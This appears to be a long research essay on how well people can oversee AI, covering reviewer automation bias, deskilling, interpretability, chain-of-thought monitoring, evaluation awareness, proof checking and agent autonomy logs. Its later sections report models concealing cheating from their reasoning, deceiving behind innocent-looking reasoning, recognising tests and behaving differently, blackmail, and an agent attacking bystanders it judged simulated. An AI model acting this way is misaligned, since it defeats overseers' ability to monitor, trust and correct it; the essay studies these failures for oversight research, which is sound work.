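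Changing how doctors and AI work together may narrow the gap. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) tested AI as a first opinion, given before the doctor's own, and as a second opinion, given after it. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports that both approaches improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources, but that the trial did not show doctors with AI outperforming AI alone.

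Overruling a machine is sometimes the right decision, though. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and AI, cites a study of 62 judges in which some did better than the algorithm's recommendations. These judges were less likely to release defendants charged with violence against an adult. The judges who did worse than the algorithm were more likely to jail people with an address in another state, which is a poor predictor of how they will behave before trial. The sample is small, but it suggests that some people know which extra facts matter, and an average over all the judges would not show this.

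### Losing the skill to check

A reviewer who seldom does the work herself may become unable to judge it. Direct evidence about experts comes mainly from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths called adenomas that can turn into cancer. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues published an observational study of 19 experienced doctors in Poland. They looked only at procedures done without AI, comparing the three months before the doctors' clinics introduced AI with the three months after. The share of procedures in which the doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that a different mix of patients or the time of year could also explain the fall.

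A later trial in Norway found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The trial was prospective but not randomised, since every doctor went through the phases in the same order. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of procedures before they had AI and 27.2% after they lost it. Inexperienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% while they had AI, but afterwards were not significantly better than at the start.

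These results conflict less than they seem to. The confidence interval for the experienced Norwegian doctors allows a fall to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. AI also made no significant difference to them while they had it, so they may never have come to rely on it. Beginners might benefit from AI. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who had trained with AI got better results later in their careers, but it was a retrospective study of only six doctors.

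Randomised trials give stronger evidence about cause, but over much shorter periods. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave some participants an AI assistant for a series of fraction problems, then removed it without warning. On the last three problems, people who had used AI solved 57%, compared with 74% for the others. Weaker participants may have been more likely to stay in the study if they had AI, so the researchers repeated the experiment with a test beforehand. Among 585 people, the gap shrank to six percentage points (71% against 77%), a small effect (d = −0.20, on a scale much like Hedges' g).

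In the second experiment, people who mostly asked the AI for answers solved 65% of the final problems, while those who asked for hints solved 76%. Participants chose how to use the AI, so other differences between them may explain part of the gap. Their pay did not depend on their answers, so some of those who lost the AI may have stopped trying.

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) found a similar pattern in a randomised trial of programmers learning an unfamiliar code library with or without AI. Using AI impaired their understanding, code reading and debugging, which they would need to supervise AI's work. InfoQ (2026) reports that among the 52 mostly junior engineers, those with AI scored 17% lower on a quiz. Those who used AI to ask about concepts scored 65% or more, while those who had it write the code scored below 40%.

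*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) covers a longer period but is observational. It follows 10,419 users of a competitive programming site from 2018 to 2025. Signs of AI use were associated with slower skill growth among most users, but not among those on the rosters of two major contests that ban AI. This may be because contestants who must eventually perform without AI have a reason to keep practising, or because the contests select people who use AI well.

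The evidence that people learn less when AI does the work for them is fairly good, and stronger than the evidence that experts lose skills they already have. For oversight, the effect on learners may matter more in the long run, because today's learners will have to replace the experts who can still check AI's work.

### Conditions under which review works

Most experiments gave people little chance to learn when to trust the AI. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind Vaccaro and colleagues' results. A typical study had a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on the right answers.

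Only 10 of the 74 papers included feedback. When people received both feedback and explanations of the AI's advice, the human and AI together tended to outperform the better of the two alone (g = 0.30), although the interval includes zero. When people received explanations but no feedback, the pair did worse than the better one alone (g = −0.31). An explanation can make wrong advice more persuasive, and people may need feedback to learn which explanations to believe. Berger and colleagues stress that the link between feedback and performance is a correlation across studies, because no study varied feedback at random.

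Wharton Executive Education (2026) reports that people in the puzzle experiments were far more likely to override wrong advice when they received rewards for accuracy and immediate feedback. But money alone may not be enough. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes an experiment with an AI that was usually wrong. People got 27% of answers right without the AI and 9% with it, and cash rewards raised the 9% to only 16%.

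The best field evidence that people can add something comes from child protection. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial of 4,681 cases in which teams of about five social workers decided which reported families to investigate. For some cases, the team could see an algorithm's score from 1 to 20, which predicted how likely the child was to enter foster care within two years. Children's hospital admissions for injuries fell by 21% when teams had the score, even though they investigated no more families overall.

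The workers used their own judgment as well as the score. The score summarised a family's history, which left them more time to consider the latest allegation, which was not in the algorithm's data. They could also consider whether a visit would help, while the algorithm only predicted risk. Grimon and Mills estimate that the workers with the algorithm did better than the algorithm would have done alone. This estimate depends on their assumptions, because they could not test it directly. Letting the algorithm decide was legally and practically impossible.

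Rajpurkar proposes another approach, in which AI reads the scans it is confident about and doctors read the rest, seeing the AI's advice only when they are unsure. This could make human review more useful, but partly by giving more decisions to the AI. It would also leave doctors without practice on ordinary scans.

Reviewers also need the power to act on what they notice. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends telling reviewers that they may override the system, training them on cases where it is known to be wrong, and making sure that overriding it doesn't hurt their careers. The last condition is hard to meet when an employer measures how many cases each reviewer completes. In 2020, the English exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm that gave about 40% of students lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The EDPS paper points out that Ofqual's external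 advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied.

### Reasons for review that accuracy does not measure

Accuracy counts every error equally. The reviewer of benefit claims corrects 150 errors and introduces 475, so she is worth keeping if the errors she corrects do, on average, more than about 3.2 times as much harm as the ones she introduces. This could easily be true in a hospital pharmacy, where the system might approve a fatal dose and a reviewer's mistake might only delay a safe one. Preventing one disaster in 10,000 decisions adds only 0.01 percentage points to accuracy. But a reviewer would have to recognise the disaster, and she would see too few to learn from. An employer could plant known errors to test whether she catches them.

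Appeals can make even a mediocre reviewer useful. Suppose she sees only appealed cases, and 60% of people with a wrong decision appeal, compared with 5% of those with a right one. She hears 775 appeals, of which 300 concern real errors. With the same habits as before, she corrects 90 errors and overturns about 24 right decisions, so accuracy rises from 95% to about 95.7%. She may do better than this, because people who appeal can give her facts the system never had. But appeals help only people who know that a system decided their case and have some idea of what went wrong.

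A reviewer can also be accountable for a decision, but only if she understood it and could have changed it. Otherwise she mainly takes the blame for the machine. European law also requires more than accuracy. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) explains that human oversight under the EU's AI Act must protect fundamental rights, including the right not to be discriminated against. A reviewer may therefore have to reject a decision that meets the developer's own statistical test of fairness.

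In courts, people may disagree about what counts as an error. *Judge AI* (2026) gave a language model the materials from earlier experiments with human judges. The model followed the law more accurately than the judges had, and its decisions closely matched those of students, whom few people would consider qualified to judge. The model did better if judges should apply the rules exactly, but some of the human "errors" may have been good judgements if judges should sometimes depart from the rules to be fair.

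### Decisions whose results appear years later

In most of these experiments, someone knew the right answer before the session began, whereas a bank may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays. Berger and colleagues found that people supervise AI better with feedback, but they note that late or noisy feedback makes learning harder. Their finding is therefore much more encouraging for work such as reading scans, where a biopsy soon shows whether the reading was right, than for parole, lending or government policy. Reviewers of those decisions are in much the same position as the participants who got no feedback.

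It is also hard to tell good review from bad when the outcome is unknown. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* points out that without an agreed right answer to compare with a reviewer's decision, it is hard to show that a machine misled her.

Short experiments can also miss later changes in people's habits. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites a study by Stevenson in which judges in Kentucky changed their decisions when they received a risk tool, then drifted back towards their old habits. A trial that lasted an afternoon would have measured only the initial change. Other reviewers might instead drift towards approving everything, especially if the system is nearly always right.

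The child protection trial partly avoids these problems because it used real cases and later hospital records, but it measured injuries, not how the children's lives turned out. These experiments support the conclusion that people often fail to notice when a better machine is wrong, but the exact error rates they found probably don't apply to decisions with distant results.

These experiments also mostly test a single answer at a time, while an AI agent may take hundreds of steps before anyone looks at the result. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) says that formal research on how programmers oversee such agents is still lacking. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that coding agents supersede human inspection. If companies accept that argument, they may stop reviewing code before anyone has measured what their reviewers catch.

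## Experiments on whether an AI's workings can be understood

People who can't judge an AI system's individual answers might still try to judge the system. They could test it on many cases before relying on it, or find out how it reaches its answers. Testing is easier, but a long run of right answers justifies less trust than most people would expect.

### What a clean test record leaves open

Suppose a chain of pharmacies tests a system that looks for dangerous prescriptions, and the system gets all 10,000 test cases right. Its true failure rate may still be above zero, and it may have passed by luck. If the system fails at a rate p, its chance of passing n independent tests is (1 − p)^n, which is about 5% for p = 0.03% and n = 10,000. A higher failure rate would make a clean record even less likely, so the chain can be 95% confident that the rate is no more than about 0.03%. Dividing 3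 by the number of tests is a quick way to get this figure.

A failure rate of 0.03% sounds safe, but over 100 million prescriptions it would mean 30,000 failures.

| Tests without a failure | Highest failure rate the record allows (95% confidence) | Failures at that rate in 100 million decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 300,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 30,000 |
| 1 million | 0.0003% | 300 |
| 300 million | 0.000001% | 1 |

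The true number may be far lower, but to show that by testing alone, the chain would need an impractical number of tests and someone who knew the right answer to each.

The calculation is also valid only if the tests are a random sample of the cases the system will handle later. If the test set included no newborns, the chain cannot use 10,000 right answers to judge the system's doses for newborns. The agent that learned to go to the coin's usual place, instead of to the coin, would have passed any number of tests with the coin there.

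People who understand how something works can predict what it will do in cases nobody has tested. An engineer who knows the strength of steel can work out what load a bridge will carry without testing every load. Nobody yet understands a large AI model well enough to predict its behaviour in this way.

### Programs that nobody understands

This problem is older than machine learning. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, devoted a chapter of *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) to what he called incomprehensible programs. Teams had built many large systems over years, patching them as problems came up, and the original programmers had often left by the time the systems became indispensable.

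As a result, Weizenbaum argued, nobody could know the criteria behind these systems' decisions, and the criteria became almost impossible to change. Anyone who altered a program without understanding it might break it beyond repair, so an organisation could add to such a system but not safely revise it. Opacity can therefore stop people from reversing a decision as well as from checking it.

Weizenbaum made an exception for programs that rest on a well-established theory, such as those that steer spacecraft. When one of these goes wrong, engineers can see that its behaviour departs from the theory and use the theory to find the fault. Machine learning usually offers no such theory. In Weizenbaum's programs, a person had at least written each line for a reason, and machine learning removes that advantage too.

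The philosopher Paul Humphreys defined the problem in *The Philosophical Novelty of Computer Simulation Methods* (2009). A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if they do not know everything about it that bears on whether to believe its result. It is essentially opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible for them to know all of this.

Opacity in this sense depends on who is looking and when. A lending model may be opaque to an applicant but not to the engineer who built it, and research might make it less opaque next year. Some opacity looks harder to remove. Even when the developer can look up every weight and each step is ordinary arithmetic, no person can follow the whole computation. A model with 100 billion weights performs roughly 200 billion simple operations for each word it writes, so someone who checked one operation a second would need about 6,300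 years to check a single word.

*How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), by the sociologist Jenna Burrell, separates opacity caused by secrecy, by a lack of training, and by the way a model works. A bank may keep its lending model secret to protect its business, and a regulator could order it to open the files. An applicant who is refused a loan may be unable to read the code, but an expert could read it for her. A large model may also work in a way that doesn't fit how people reason, so even an expert with full access can't explain the refusal. Disclosure laws do little about this third problem, which interpretability research tries to solve.

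### How researchers look inside a model

While a model processes an input, it computes long lists of intermediate numbers called activations. Interpretability researchers try to work out what these numbers represent and how the model uses them.

The simplest tool is a probe. To find out whether a model represents the difference between true and false statements, a researcher might give it 1,000 of each and record its activations. She then fits a formula that multiplies each activation by a number and adds up the results, so that true statements get high scores and false ones get low scores. If the formula also works on new statements, the activations contain the information. Probes take little computation to run, and developers have begun to use them in some products. But a probe only detects what the researcher chose to look for, and it doesn't show that the model uses the information. To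 test that, she has to change the activations and see whether the model's answer changes.

Learned features let researchers study a model without guessing in advance which concepts it represents. A single unit in a model usually responds to many unrelated things, probably because the model represents far more concepts than it has units. So researchers train a second, simpler network to rewrite the model's activations as a sum of a few patterns, called features, from a list of millions. They label each feature by looking at the passages that trigger it most strongly. Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic did this for Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024. One feature responded to mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, and when they amplified it enough, the model described itself as the bridge. The labels are human guesses, but researchers can test them with this kind of intervention.

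The features also gave an incomplete account of the activations that Templeton and colleagues studied. They explained at least 65% of the variation, so up to 35% may have gone unexplained, and a rare but dangerous behaviour could lie in that part.

Circuit tracing goes further by measuring how features affect each other. Researchers replace parts of the model with a stand-in made of features. For a single prompt, they calculate how much each feature contributes to later features and to the answer. They draw these contributions as a diagram and remove the weak connections until a person can read it. Finally, they suppress or swap features in the original model to see whether the answer changes as the diagram predicts.

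Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The diagram showed that it answered in two steps. Dallas activated features for Texas, which together with the request for a capital led to Austin. When the researchers changed the first step by swapping the Texas features for California ones, the model answered Sacramento.

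Their study of addition is more troubling for anyone who hopes to learn how a model works by asking it. To add 36 and 59, the model used one path to estimate the size of the answer and another to compute the last digit. It got the right answer, but when the researchers asked how it had done the sum, its explanation described carrying the one, as schoolchildren do, rather than the process they had found.

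Lindsey and colleagues reported that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, the diagrams captured only part of what the model was doing. Analysing a prompt of a few dozen words could take a person several hours. At three hours each, the bank that decides 20,000 loan applications a day would need 7,500 people working eight-hour days to trace its decisions, and at the reported success rate they would fail on most of them.

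Automation might reduce this labour. In April 2026 Anthropic published an examination of Claude Mythos Preview that used "activation verbalizers", tools that describe a model's activations in words. The blogger akulakov highlights a case in which the model deceived someone while its written reasoning looked innocent, and only the internal evidence revealed the deception. Such work can catch what readers of the model's output would miss. But an AI tool writes these descriptions, so someone has to check them.

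The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government research organisation, interviewed 25 experts and reviewed the literature for a report it published in May 2026. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* summarises the conclusion that existing oversight still works fairly well but depends on conditions that are likely to weaken, and that newer methods are not mature enough to compensate. Researchers can now explain some individual answers in convincing detail, but they can't inspect a whole model and certify that it contains nothing dangerous.

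### Why researchers turned to the chain of thought

Reading a model's chain of thought takes much less work than studying its activations. It became the main way to see how models reason because most of them reason in written language, as Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) explain in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a paper with contributors from most of the leading AI companies.

Nearly all leading models have used a design called the transformer. A transformer produces text piece by piece and passes each piece through a fixed number of layers of calculation, with results moving only from earlier layers to later ones. To start a new calculation from a late result, the model has to output text and then process that text as input. This text, called the chain of thought, therefore serves as working memory, much as paper does for a person doing long division. If a task takes more consecutive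 steps than the layers allow, some of the reasoning must pass through the text.

Models also tend to write down reasoning when they don't need to, because they learned from human writing. Korbak and colleagues consider this habit much less reliable than a need to write reasoning down. A model might lose the habit in training, or depart from it in the cases that matter. When a model does need to write its reasoning down, hiding it should be harder, though the model could still use words in ways that people don't understand.

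In practice, models have been surprisingly open in their chains of thought. Some have written "Let's hack" when they were about to exploit a flaw in a test. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports a test of how much reading a model's reasoning can help, in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had to spot sabotage by other AI agents. At a false alarm rate of 1.5%, GPT-6 Astra caught 99% of the sabotage when it could see the agents' reasoning as well as their actions, and 54% when it saw only the actions. *Monitoring Monitorability* likewise found that reading the reasoning worked better than watching actions alone, and that longer chains of thought were usually easier to monitor.

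An AI's actions sometimes look innocent on their own, so its reasoning is the main clue that something is wrong. In *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch*, Brodsky (2026) reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail in these cases.

### More reasoning without written steps

If long reasoning has to pass through text, researchers can estimate how much a model could do out of sight by forbidding it to write anything before its answer. AISI has done this with maths problems. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, without written steps, solved problems that would take a strong contest student about 40 minutes. The models AISI had tested before it could solve only problems that would take such a student about 6 minutes or less.

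*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* supports this with a broader set of 37 benchmarks. It estimates that the task length at which Astra succeeds half the time without written steps is probably 15 to 40 minutes, compared with 3 minutes for the earlier GPT-5.5. On competition maths alone, Astra's accuracy without written steps was 77%, up from 39%.

This estimate is rough. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the benchmarks, so the tests were too easy to show the limits of its ability. The researchers added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed Astra would fail them all. That lowered one version of the estimate from 150 minutes to 19. A reader objected that nothing in the data justified the assumption, and the researchers agreed that they needed longer tasks. At an 80% success rate, Astra managed only tasks of about a minute and a half. It also did badly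 at some short puzzles, solving 31% of the sudokus.

Even so, the change came much sooner than the same researchers had forecast. They tested Astra in September 2026. Their earlier work, based on models up to April 2026, predicted that this measure could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

Meaningless text can also help a model solve problems. When the researchers added the numbers from 1 to 500 after a maths question, Astra's accuracy rose by about 12 percentage points, although it still wrote no reasoning. The extra text seems to let the model do more calculation. So even when a model needs text to solve a problem, that text may not contain the solution in a form people can read.

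The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI as reporting a "substantial decrease" in how well people can monitor the model's chain of thought. This does not settle whether Astra is dangerous. One commenter on the benchmark study argued that even four minutes of hidden planning is enough for a person to consider how to escape and which harmless-looking steps would help. Another replied that even an hour would not be enough to plan a long project or get past good monitors, provided that AI companies were competent, but found the trend extremely worrying.

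A different design could let models reason without text. Researchers have built models that carry their reasoning forward as activations instead of words, and the experts AISI interviewed disagreed about whether this "latent reasoning" would replace the current approach. Korbak and colleagues recommend that developers measure how readable a model's reasoning is, publish the result, and consider it before adopting a new design. Developers could also go back to an earlier version of a model if training had made its reasoning harder to follow.

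A developer that followed this advice might have to give up a more capable model while its rivals did not. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, therefore proposes that companies let outside evaluators verify reports on how much consecutive reasoning their models can do out of sight. The reports would cover internal prototypes, and evaluators could rely on staff interviews and a channel for whistleblowers, so companies wouldn't have to reveal their designs. Governments and customers could then see the trend, though the reports wouldn't stop it.

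### How training can hide what a model does

Developers can also make chains of thought less truthful by accident. They usually reward a model only for its final answer. If they start to penalize reasoning that describes misbehavior, the model may learn to misbehave without writing about it.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes an accident of this kind at Google, in which a training run mistakenly applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning too. The number of shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Counting only the shortcuts mentioned in the text would therefore have greatly overstated the model's improvement.

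Google says this is why it doesn't penalise what models write in their reasoning. That policy addresses direct pressure on the chain of thought, but Korbak and colleagues describe indirect pressure that is harder to avoid. The same weights produce the reasoning and the answer, so training a model to give answers that look good may also teach it to write reasoning that looks good. Developers who find cheating by reading the reasoning, and then fix the tasks that allowed it, may gradually select for models whose reasoning doesn't reveal their cheating. Publishing chains of thought could make this worse, because companies would want to train away anything embarrassing.

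Models also leave things out of their reasoning when nobody has trained them to. AISI tested leading models for cheating in July 2026, and The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that the models often did not mention the cheating in their reasoning. When the testers asked about it afterwards, the models called the cheating wrong less than half the time.

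Even when people can read an AI's reasoning, it may justify an action badly. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied simulated versions of a security test in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 attacked people who had nothing to do with its task. The model often concluded, for unsound reasons, that these people were part of the simulation. It frequently attacked even in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people. A monitor that accepted the model's written reasoning would have let the attack go ahead.

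*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report on AISI's latest tests, found that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. Recent models were also better than earlier ones at avoiding monitors. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially where misbehaviour is hard to hide or requires long reasoning, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

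Mills (2026), in *AI models are becoming unknowable*, suggests that AI may be getting safer and harder to monitor at the same time. That is possible, but much of the evidence that a model is safe comes from testing it and reading its reasoning. As these methods become less informative, people have less reason to believe that models are getting safer.

### Models that notice they are being tested

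AI models can increasingly tell, or at least suspect, that they are being tested. 凤凰网科技 reports that in one of AISI's tests before the release of Claude Mythos 5.2, in 96% of runs the model considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told about a monitor.

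A model may consider that it is being tested without believing it, and a model that suspects a test may behave no differently. But some models do behave differently. In the blackmail experiment, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed far less often when it said the situation was a test.

The pharmacy chain's calculation holds only if the system treats test cases like real ones. Suppose the system passes 10,000 test cases but suspects that 96% of them are tests. If the chain excludes those as a precaution, only 400 remain. With 400 passes, the failure rate could still be as high as about 0.75%, or 750,000 failures in 100 million decisions, 25 times the earlier upper limit. Running more tests of the same kind won't fix this if the system recognises those too.

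Asking the model isn't a reliable way to find out how often this happens. In the April examination of Mythos Preview, akulakov writes, the internal evidence indicated that the model recognised an evaluation in about 29% of test sessions without saying so. Researchers needed interpretability to find this, because neither the model's answers nor its chain of thought showed it. Interpretability would be even more useful if researchers could reliably switch the recognition off and see what the model did then.

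Experts disagree about how much weight to give bad behaviour in artificial tests, because a model that harms people it believes are simulated might never harm real ones. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence, since Mythos 5 often had no good grounds for thinking the people were simulated. This seems right, because a model that can convince itself that a real situation is a test is dangerous to real people.

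### Opaque drugs and opaque experts

The philosopher Alex John London argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that people already trust many things they don't understand. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they have used lithium as a mood stabiliser for decades although how it works remains uncertain. London concludes that when knowledge of causes is incomplete, as it often is in medicine, carefully testing whether something works can matter more than explaining how. Demanding an explanation could even lead to deaths if the explainable system is less accurate.

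For many uses, this is a good argument. A hospital shouldn't replace a well-tested system for reading scans with a worse one merely because people can understand how the worse one works. But the comparison with drugs depends on features that AI systems often lack.

Old trials of aspirin still count because a tablet sold today contains the same molecule as one sold ten years ago, whereas developers replace AI models every few months. A drug is for a few conditions, but a general-purpose model may do anything from drafting contracts to running a factory, and no trial covers all of that. Drug regulators also continue to collect reports after approval, because trials can miss rare side effects. If none of 3,000 patients in a trial suffers a certain side effect, up to about one patient in 1,000 might still get it. Regulators can collect these reports because they know which drug a patient took,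 but for much AI use, nobody has a record of which model was used.

Human experts are opaque too. Nobody can trace the activity in a surgeon's brain, and a surgeon's account of her own reasoning may be as inaccurate as the model's account of addition. But people have long experience of how experts go wrong, and they have built safeguards against those errors, such as licences, second opinions and cross-examination. Surgeons also differ in the mistakes they make, whereas thousands of copies of one model may all make the same mistake at once.

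A second opinion also requires someone roughly as skilled. Patients who don't understand their surgeon can rely on other surgeons who do. If AI systems outperform every surgeon, the only second opinion at that level comes from another AI system, which may have been trained on much the same data. So the analogy weakens as AI surpasses human experts.

### Checking an answer without understanding its source

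People can check the answers to some problems without trusting whoever solved them. A sudoku may take an hour to solve but a minute to check, no matter who filled in the numbers or how. Proofs can also be checked without trusting their source if they are complete enough for a computer to check. The checking program confirms that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. It can be small enough for people to examine closely, even if the proof runs to millions of lines.

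Software engineers can use such proofs to show that a program has a certain property, but writing them used to be so slow that few tried. The proof for seL4, the core of a secure operating system, took 20 person-years. In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in some cases after fixing faults it had found. Nobody had to understand how Claude came up with the proofs, because a wrong proof would have failed the check.

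A proof can also cover far more inputs than testing can. One of these proofs shows that test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. An input of only 16 bytes has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values, so no one could test them all.

This method is the best reply to the worry about opacity, because people could let a system they neither understand nor trust do valuable work as long as they can verify the result. Better AI strengthens the method by making proofs easier to produce. Of the two insurance firms, the careful one lost because checking cost more than the errors it prevented. A cheap automatic check would remove that disadvantage.

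But a proof guarantees only the property that someone wrote down. The RISC-V result covers programs that do one thing at a time and inputs up to the set size. It doesn't show that the library does what its users need. A program could provably never crash and still send a payment to the wrong person. People therefore still have to decide which properties matter and read the formal statement carefully to check that it matches what they meant. If they leave that to AI as well, they will know only that one piece of machine output agrees with another.

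### Decisions that have no such check

Most decisions that affect how people live can't be written as statements for a computer to prove. People can often check some of the consequences, but not what they would most need to know.

| Decision | What people can check later | What they can't check directly |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a scan shows cancer | The biopsy, if the patient has one | Cancers in patients who were sent home and never came back |
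| Whether to grant a loan | Whether the borrower repays | Whether a refused applicant would have repaid |
| Whether to release a prisoner | Whether the person reoffends | Whether someone kept in prison would have reoffended |
| Whether to raise interest rates | Inflation and employment afterwards | What would have happened at another rate |
| How to divide money between schools and hospitals | Exam results and waiting times | Whether the division was right, since people disagree about what matters more |

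Repetition helps with some of these decisions. The bank could lend to some refused applicants at random, but a court could hardly release prisoners at random, and a government can't run a war, a currency reform or a constitutional change several times to compare the results. Before acting on decisions that can't be tested this way, people often have nothing to judge by except a reason they can examine.

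A model's advice is harder to evaluate when its effects are delayed. If a model recommends a pension reform whose effects take 30 years to appear, people will have replaced the model many times before they learn whether it was right. They might accept the advice anyway because the model has done well in other fields. Proving theorems and writing secure software is evidence of ability, but it doesn't show that a model balances the interests of old and young people in a way that voters would accept.

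Accountability also depends on officials being able to give reasons for their decisions. In *Suspicious Minds*, O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue that AI which people can't monitor undermines accountability, and that developers should not give up the ability to examine their systems in exchange for more capability. A court that reviews a minister's decision asks what the minister considered and whether he ignored something the law required him to weigh. If he followed a model whose workings nobody can explain, he can truthfully answer that the model has usually been right. The court could not tell whether the model was right this time, or whether its answer took account of the person who brought the case.

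## Records of which decisions people already hand to AI

People already let AI systems make decisions that people can't verify with a proof. AI developers hold the largest records of this, because they log how customers use their products. Evidence for other fields comes from government pilots, court cases and journalism.

### How programmers supervise their agents

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on logs from late 2025 and early 2026. The logs cover Claude Code, the company's programming agent, and a random sample of nearly a million individual actions by agents that customers built on its models. For Claude Code, Anthropic measured how long the agent worked before stopping, how often people let it act without asking, and how often they interrupted it.

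The median stretch of work lasted about 45 seconds. The longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes in October to over 45 minutes in January, then shrank somewhat as many new users arrived. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without any approval in about 20% of sessions. By their 750th session, users did so in more than 40% of sessions.

Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners. Anthropic concludes that people stop approving each step and instead watch the work and step in when needed. That may be partly right, but an interruption doesn't always correct a mistake. By Anthropic's count, 32% of interruptions supplied corrections or missing technical context, while 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more human input.

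For the customers' agents, Claude classified from context whether a person was involved in each action. It found signs of a person in 73% of actions and rated only 0.8% as irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Human involvement fell from 87% of actions on the simplest tasks to 67% on the most complex, so people seem to supervise less closely where mistakes may be hardest to notice. Staff who checked the classifications found that Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so Anthropic treats the figures as upper bounds. However, customers may also review work later, where Anthropic can't see it.

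### What approval catches

Claude Code used to ask for permission before each command by default. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests. Most of the commands were probably safe, so Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers and replace one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command.

The testers stopped 143 of these commands, or 13.6%. They stopped about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check, which also uses AI, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers stopped only 6 that the automated check missed.

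The testers had less reason to be careful than a programmer whose own files are at risk. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, because agents that don't stop to ask can work for longer. But other evidence also suggests that people approve requests without much thought. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. In interviews for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), one programmer admitted to approving requests without much thought when in a rush. Several others skipped the reasoning that agents displayed because there was too much of it.

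Many users had already stopped approving each command. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission requests. In August 2026 Anthropic made the automated check the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans, though it still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves. If the test results carry over to real work, the change makes the agent safer. It also removes a decision that was formally left to people, though they seldom really made it.

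*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) partly blames the design of agents. Developers mostly judge agents by speed, accuracy and volume of work, and treat human oversight as a separate matter. The paper argues that a person in the loop is a safeguard only if she can see for herself what is happening.

### Handing over tasks and handing over goals

The users who approved 97% of commands rejected 39% of the plans Claude proposed. They seem to have cared more about what the agent was trying to do than how it did it.

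Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) measured who made the decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by some 235,000 people. A model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and classified them by who had made them. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change.

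Someone who hands over only execution still sets the goal, so she can remain in control. The people who understood their task best delegated more work at a time. Each instruction from an expert set off about 12 actions, compared with 5 for a novice, and expert sessions succeeded more often. The 30% of planning decisions that people left to the agent matter more for control. If the agent decides what counts as finished, its user may accept a result without working out what she wanted. The study excludes sessions that run without a person present, which make up a substantial share of use.

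Outside programming, people sometimes ask AI what they should value. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer service. They looked for conversations that could disempower someone by distorting their picture of reality, replacing their value judgements, or leading them to act against their values. A model graded each of these three risks as none, mild, moderate or severe, and its grades were within one level of human graders' in over 95% of cases.

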